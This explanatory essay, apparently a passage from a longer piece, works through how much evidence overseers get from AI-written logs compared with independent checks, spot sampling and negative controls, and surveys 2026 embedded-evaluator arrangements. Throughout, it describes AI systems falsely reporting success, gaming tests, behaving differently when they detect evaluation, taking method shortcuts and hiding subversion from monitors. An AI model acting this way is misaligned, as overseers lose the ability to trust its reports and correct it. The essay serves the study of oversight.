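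Training can also reduce false accounts. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat, and concluded that training methods have a large effect. But graders can penalise only the false reports they catch. If a model would make 100 false reports and training removes the 80 that graders can recognise, the remaining 20 are ones that graders believe. An evaluator who relied on the same checks would measure a false-report rate of zero.

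## How should an overseer weigh a record written by the system under audit?

Suppose an AI system has moved a company's customer records to a new database, and an overseer has to decide whether to accept the work. Based on past jobs of this kind, there is an 80% chance that the system did it properly. The system's log ends with the word "passed", which the system writes after 98% of the jobs it does properly and 60% of the jobs it gets wrong. These rates are invented, since measured rates of false accounts differ widely between models and tasks.

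Of 1,000 such jobs, the system does 800 properly and logs 784 of them as passed. It gets the other 200 wrong and logs 120 of those as passed. Of the 904 jobs logged as passed, 784 were done properly, so a logged pass raises the overseer's confidence that a job was done properly only from 80% to 87%.

The overseer could instead copy the finished database to a separate machine and test it there. Suppose this test also passes 98% of good jobs but only 5% of bad ones. It would pass 784 good jobs and ten bad ones, so a pass would raise the probability that a job is good from the original 80% to 99%.

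| Evidence | How often it appears after a good job | How often it appears after a bad job | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, from a prior of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system logs "passed" | 98% | 60% | 1.6 | 87% |
| A re-run passes, but the system could edit the tests | 98% | 40% | 2.5 | 91% |
| A re-run passes, and the system could not touch the tests | 98% | 5% | 20 | 99% |
| The system logs "failed" | 2% | 40% | 0.05 | 17% |

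The log and the separate re-run have the same true-report rate. They differ as evidence because the system could write "passed" in its log whatever it had done, but it couldn't write the result of the re-run. An overseer should ask who could have written a record before asking how detailed or orderly it is. The second row shows why this question also applies to the tests, the reference answers and the settings that control what the machine runs. A tamper-evident log doesn't help, because it would preserve a false "passed" just as well as a true one.

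The last row shows that the same author can be credible about some things but not others. The system rarely reports a good job as a failure, so its reports of failure are much stronger evidence than its reports of success.

Some records come from monitoring software that the system is not supposed to control. An overseer should treat these records as independent of the system only after someone has tried to break that separation. A staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

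### A right answer from the wrong method

Even a separate re-run tests only what the overseer thought to test. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, Data & Society, July 2026) describes a biology laboratory that tested AI agents on its own routine work. In one task, the agent was supposed to use videos of walking fruit flies to work out each fly's average speed with a small light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Instead, it used one fly's speed to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed.

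The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Rerunning the code on another computer would have given the same acceptable number. The overseer would need to run it on data where the shortcut gives a different answer, such as a group in which the best-recorded fly is unusually slow.

A second problem in the same laboratory was harder to see. Some programming languages number the frames of a video from zero and others from one. An agent that overlooks this when moving data between them attaches every label to the wrong frame. The code runs without an error and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher's quick check for gross mistakes was to see whether a walking fly's left and right legs moved alternately, but they would still alternate if every label were one frame off.

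Passi and Singh use such cases to show the limits of *post-hoc auditing*, reconstructing an agent's actions once it has finished. People may not have time to read the records. In a study they cite, five cooperating agents answered a question about which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Sixty logs of that length would take about 30 hours to read at 240 words a minute.

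Instead of relying on the record, an overseer might ask the agent to explain what it did. Passi and Singh call this a poor substitute, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The explanation is also another record written by the same agent. Passi and Singh add that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people stop expecting mistakes. That fits the experiments in which viewers caught fewer fakes when fakes were rare. Passi and Singh's laboratory cases show that these failures happen, but not how often.

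### Tasks that cannot succeed

The overseer needs to know the false-report rate, which was 60% in the example, to judge how much evidence a logged "passed" provides. Negative controls can measure that rate. For example, the overseer can ask the system to restore a file from a backup that doesn't contain it. Kamitani and Shirakawa trace the principle to Francis Bacon's "table of absence", a list of cases where a property should be absent, which an investigator checks to make sure it is.

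Suppose the overseer sets 300 impossible jobs and the system admits failure on all of them. This doesn't show that its false-report rate is zero. If the rate is $q$ and the jobs are independent, the chance of seeing no false claims in 300 jobs is

$$(1-q)^{300}.$$

If 1% of tests produced a false claim, the chance of seeing none in 300 tests would be about 5%. At any higher rate the chance would be smaller, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the rate. For $n$ tests with no false claims, the bound is roughly $3/n$.

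The bound limits how far an overseer can trust the tests. The true-report rate can't exceed 100%, so if the false-report rate may be as high as 1%, a cautious overseer can't give the system's claim of success a likelihood ratio above 100. That ratio is more than enough for routine work. The table shows what it means for a hard job that the system had only a 1% chance of completing.

| Impossible jobs with no false claim | 95% upper bound on the false-report rate | Highest likelihood ratio this supports | Posterior for the hard job |
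|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 20 | 17% |
| 300 | 1% | 100 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 99% |

The bound is deliberately cautious. If an overseer considered every possible rate equally likely before the tests, Laplace's rule of succession would give a probability of 1 in 302 that the system makes a false claim on the next impossible job. The likelihood ratio could then be about 300 instead of 100. With either method, making the ratio ten times as large requires about ten times as many clean tests.

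The tests also have to match the way people use the system. Suppose that in practice the system makes 20 independent attempts and reports the best, as in Kamitani and Shirakawa's example. A false-report rate of 1% on single attempts then becomes 18%, but tests of single attempts would still show about 1%.

Whether a system reports failure accurately can also depend on why the job is impossible. It may report that a file is missing, yet report success when its program almost works and fails only on unusual input. Real failures are more often of the second kind. The overseer therefore needs to test with impossible jobs that resemble the ones the system gets wrong in practice, and to repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

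### Checking entries at random

Spot checks work on real jobs. The overseer picks entries from the log at random and compares each with evidence from elsewhere, for example by counting the rows in the new database or asking the manager whose approval the log records. If 5% of the entries are false, the chance that 60 random checks find at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%.$$

The number of checks an overseer needs depends heavily on the share of false entries but barely on the length of the log, so 60 checks work about as well on 100,000 entries as on 10,000. A 95% chance of finding at least one false entry takes about 300 checks if 1% of entries are false and about 3,000 if 0.1% are. If only one entry in a log of 10,000 is false, 60 checks have about a 0.6% chance of finding it.

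Spot checks are therefore good at finding repeated behavior but often miss rare events. If one false entry could do serious harm, as with a payment or a deleted archive, the overseer should check every entry of that type and sample the rest.

These figures hold only if each check recognises any false entry it examines. If the checks catch only half of those entries, the chance of finding one falls from 95% to 78%. Rereading an entry to see whether it sounds right would catch far fewer.

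Sampling the log can't reveal what the system left out of it. To find omissions, the overseer has to pick random items from an outside record, such as the list of files changed on the server, and look for them in the log. Similarly, financial auditors trace entries in the accounts back to invoices to find invented sales, and trace invoices forward to the accounts to find unrecorded ones.

### When the system can tell a test from real work

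Negative controls fail most badly if the system behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the worst case, it always tells the truth in tests that it recognises. Only the tests it mistakes for real work then measure anything. If $s$ is the share of tests that it mistakes for real work, the upper bound from 300 clean tests becomes

$$\frac{1\%}{s}.$$

If the system mistakes every test for real work, the bound stays at 1%. If it mistakes one test in ten for real work, the bound rises to 10%. At one in 100, the bound is about 99%, so the 300 clean results give the overseer almost no information.

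Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Training may also teach a model to do well on a test without changing what it does elsewhere. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply taught their models to game the published alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend.

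An overseer usually doesn't know $s$. Asking the system whether it thinks it is being tested produces another report from the system. Building tests from real jobs, with one necessary file removed, should raise $s$, but nobody can be sure by how much.

Spot checks avoid this weakness if the overseer chooses the entries after the log is complete, because there is no separate test for the system to recognise. But if overseers always check code and never check meeting notes, training can make the system accurate about code while leaving its false statements about meetings untouched. Choosing entries at random from the whole log prevents this, provided the overseer can check every type of entry.

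The overseer can also check real jobs that were later found to have failed, perhaps through a customer complaint, and count how often the system had reported success. Those jobs would not have looked like tests. But the count includes only failures that somebody noticed, so it will leave out the best-hidden ones.

### What a second AI can add

People can't read all the logs, so an overseer can give them to another AI system. This can save a great deal of time, but the second system can't recover information that the logs leave out.

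In the original example, the system logged "passed" for 784 good jobs and 120 bad ones. Suppose half of the 120 bad logs show some sign of the failure, such as a test the system never ran, and the other 60 look exactly like logs of good jobs. A perfect reviewer would reject the first 60 and accept everything else, leaving 784 good jobs among 844, which would raise the overseer's confidence from 87% to 93%. A more realistic reviewer, who caught 80% of the visible signs and wrongly rejected 5% of the good jobs, would raise it to 91%.

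Adding reviewers could bring the result close to 93% but never above it, because no reader can tell a good job from a bad one when both leave the same log. This is the common-source ceiling again, with the system's log as the common source. Kamitani and Shirakawa apply the data-processing inequality to AI graders in the same way, concluding that a grader that sees only the finished output adds no evidence about whether the claim is true.

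They make an exception for what they call an oracle, a separate check that a fake can't easily pass. If the second AI can open the new database and count the rows, it is doing a re-run, and the 93% limit no longer applies. In the experiments on AI research systems described earlier, the AI auditor's verdict was nearly useless when it had only the paper and became useful when it also had the logs and code.

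The reviewer also has a false-report rate, which the overseer can measure by mixing in logs from jobs known to have failed and counting how many of those the reviewer approves. Measuring it matters even more if the reviewer and the system run on the same model, since they may overlook the same things.

### Two auditors and a clean log

If an honest system and one that hides its failures would both produce a clean log, the log has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two explanations, and an auditor who reads it should not become more confident in either. An auditor who trusts the system would be wrong to take the log as a sign of honesty, as would a suspicious auditor who takes it as a sign that the system hides its failures well.

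Both might understandably feel that the log supported them, though, because it rules out a third possibility, that the system failed and reported the failure.

| Possibility | Trusting auditor before | Trusting auditor after | Suspicious auditor before | Suspicious auditor after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system did the job properly | 90% | 98% | 50% | 56% |
| It failed and logged the failure | 8% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
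| It failed and hid the failure | 2% | 2% | 40% | 44% |

The trusting auditor is right to be more confident that the job went well, and the suspicious auditor is right to think concealment more likely than before. But the log doesn't change how likely either auditor considers good work relative to concealment, which is still 45 times as likely for the trusting auditor and 1.25 times as likely for the suspicious one. If the suspicious auditor raised the probability of concealment from 40% to 80% because the log was "too clean", they would be using their prior twice, as in the two-observer model.

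A clean log, meaning one that records no mistakes, can be suspicious if honest systems normally record some. Suppose an honest system records a mistake in one job out of ten, while a concealing system does so in one out of 100. A clean log then favours concealment by only 1.1 to 1, while a log with an admitted mistake favours honesty by 10 to 1. But 25 clean logs in a row would favour concealment by about 11 to 1 if the jobs were independent. Admitted mistakes become less useful as evidence if training rewards small confessions, because concealing systems would then make them too.

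### When the record shows wrongdoing

An overseer should weigh evidence against a system the same way. Suppose one job in 1,000 involves sabotage, and a monitoring program raises an alarm in 90% of those jobs and in 1% of innocent ones. An alarm then increases the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to about 8%. That is easily enough to justify a closer look, but not enough to conclude that the system is guilty.

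An alarm is worth keeping on record even though most alarms are false. If another monitor with a different source of information also raises an alarm, and its errors are unrelated to the first monitor's, the probability rises from 8% to 89%. An overseer who had deleted the first alarm as noise would estimate only 8%. A second program that reads the same log may add almost nothing, for the same reason that a second AI reviewer adds little.

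Somebody may also have forged the evidence. A transcript in which a chatbot plans a crime is plain text, and a rival company, an angry customer or someone looking for attention could write one in a minute. Somebody nearly always has a motive to do this to a famous system, so an anonymous transcript can provide only limited evidence. The developer usually has the original on its servers and could settle the question by releasing it. A refusal counts against the developer only to the extent that an innocent company would be more willing to release the original, and innocent companies also have customers' privacy to protect.

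A developer can also try to use the possibility of forgery to discredit genuine evidence, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. It can say that a real transcript is fake, or that it came from a test in which someone told the model to misbehave.

A system's confession may be weak evidence too. If it confesses in 60% of the cases where it cheated and 30% of the cases where it didn't, a confession only doubles the odds that it cheated. An overseer can measure the rate of false confessions with another negative control, by accusing the system of cheating on jobs where other records show that it followed the rules.

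### Agreeing on the test before seeing the result

The two auditors can still settle their disagreement if they choose evidence that the system didn't write. Before the separate re-run, each can write down how a pass or a failure would change their confidence that the job was done properly.

| Result of the re-run | Trusting auditor, starting at 98% | Suspicious auditor, starting at 56% |
|---|---|---|
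| Pass | 99.9% | 96% |
| Failure | 49% | 3% |

After a pass, the two auditors would nearly agree. After a failure, the trusting auditor would be undecided and could reasonably ask for another re-run. A second failure, if its errors were unrelated to those of the first, would lower that auditor's estimate to 2%. Writing these figures down makes it harder for the suspicious auditor to say after a pass that the system must have corrupted the test machine, or for the trusting auditor to say after a failure that the tests were unfair. If either thinks this could happen, they should raise it beforehand, while they can still change the machine or the tests.

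Organisations can do this on a larger scale. Passi and Singh recommend that anyone deploying AI agents define in advance what counts as an incident and who may demand records or an independent review, so that access doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill after something has gone wrong. They would count using a wrong method as an incident, which would cover the fruit-fly case even though the answer was right.

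Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. To test such a claim, both sides have to say what would count against it. Cotra doubts that the field is ready for this, because companies don't yet make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Her objection is a good reason to begin with narrower claims, such as how often a model reports success on jobs it failed.

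### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Most people can't run any of these checks on the leading AI companies' internal systems, so they have had to rely on what the companies publish. That began to change in late 2026, after agents built by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

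On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff were getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Older terms still governed Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes' *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Under those terms, METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

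OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and describes arrangements with four outside organisations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table compares three of these arrangements, using METR's terms for the Anthropic reports that METR published in November.

| Evaluator | Access | What the company can keep out of the report | What the evaluator can say about the limits |
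|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal data and interviews with staff | Any non-public information | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affected its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Which requests for more access OpenAI declined |

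The right to disclose redactions matters because a company that can't easily fake evidence may still hide it. If readers know that something is missing, they can ask whether the company was more likely to remove bad news than good. They learn less when a rule bars publication regardless of the findings. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce can publish nothing about internal-only models, so readers can't infer from its silence whether the findings were good or bad. The OpenAI board committee that oversees safety will get the full version.

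Disclosing a redaction doesn't replace the evidence, though. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Readers can't check this estimate against the missing evidence, so they have to decide how far to trust METR. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists some facts relevant to that decision. METR took no payment, but it acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of its team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power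 between safety and making models more capable.

Access still let METR reach a judgment with more confidence than outsiders could have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of that report and other internal data. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

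Assessors have narrower access at OpenAI than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he spoke of "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

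Conversations with staff can point an evaluator to records that nobody thought to hand over. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so.

A spot check can show that few records are bad only if the evaluator chooses the sample at random. If the company picked the sample, 60 clean transcripts would not show that fewer than 5% of all transcripts are bad. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes for METR's work at OpenAI are promising here, because METR is to set its own priorities and take samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

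Apollo Research plans to examine whether models have tried to subvert their developers' controls during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The second question has to be answered first, because if models could hide their attempts, a record with no attempts in it would be another clean log that both auditors could interpret in their own way.

Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. If the company's understanding is based on logs that its AI systems wrote, even an evaluator with full access will inherit the errors in those logs. The way to avoid this is for the evaluator to run separate tests. Transluce can use some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models, but its pilot was not due to begin until early December.
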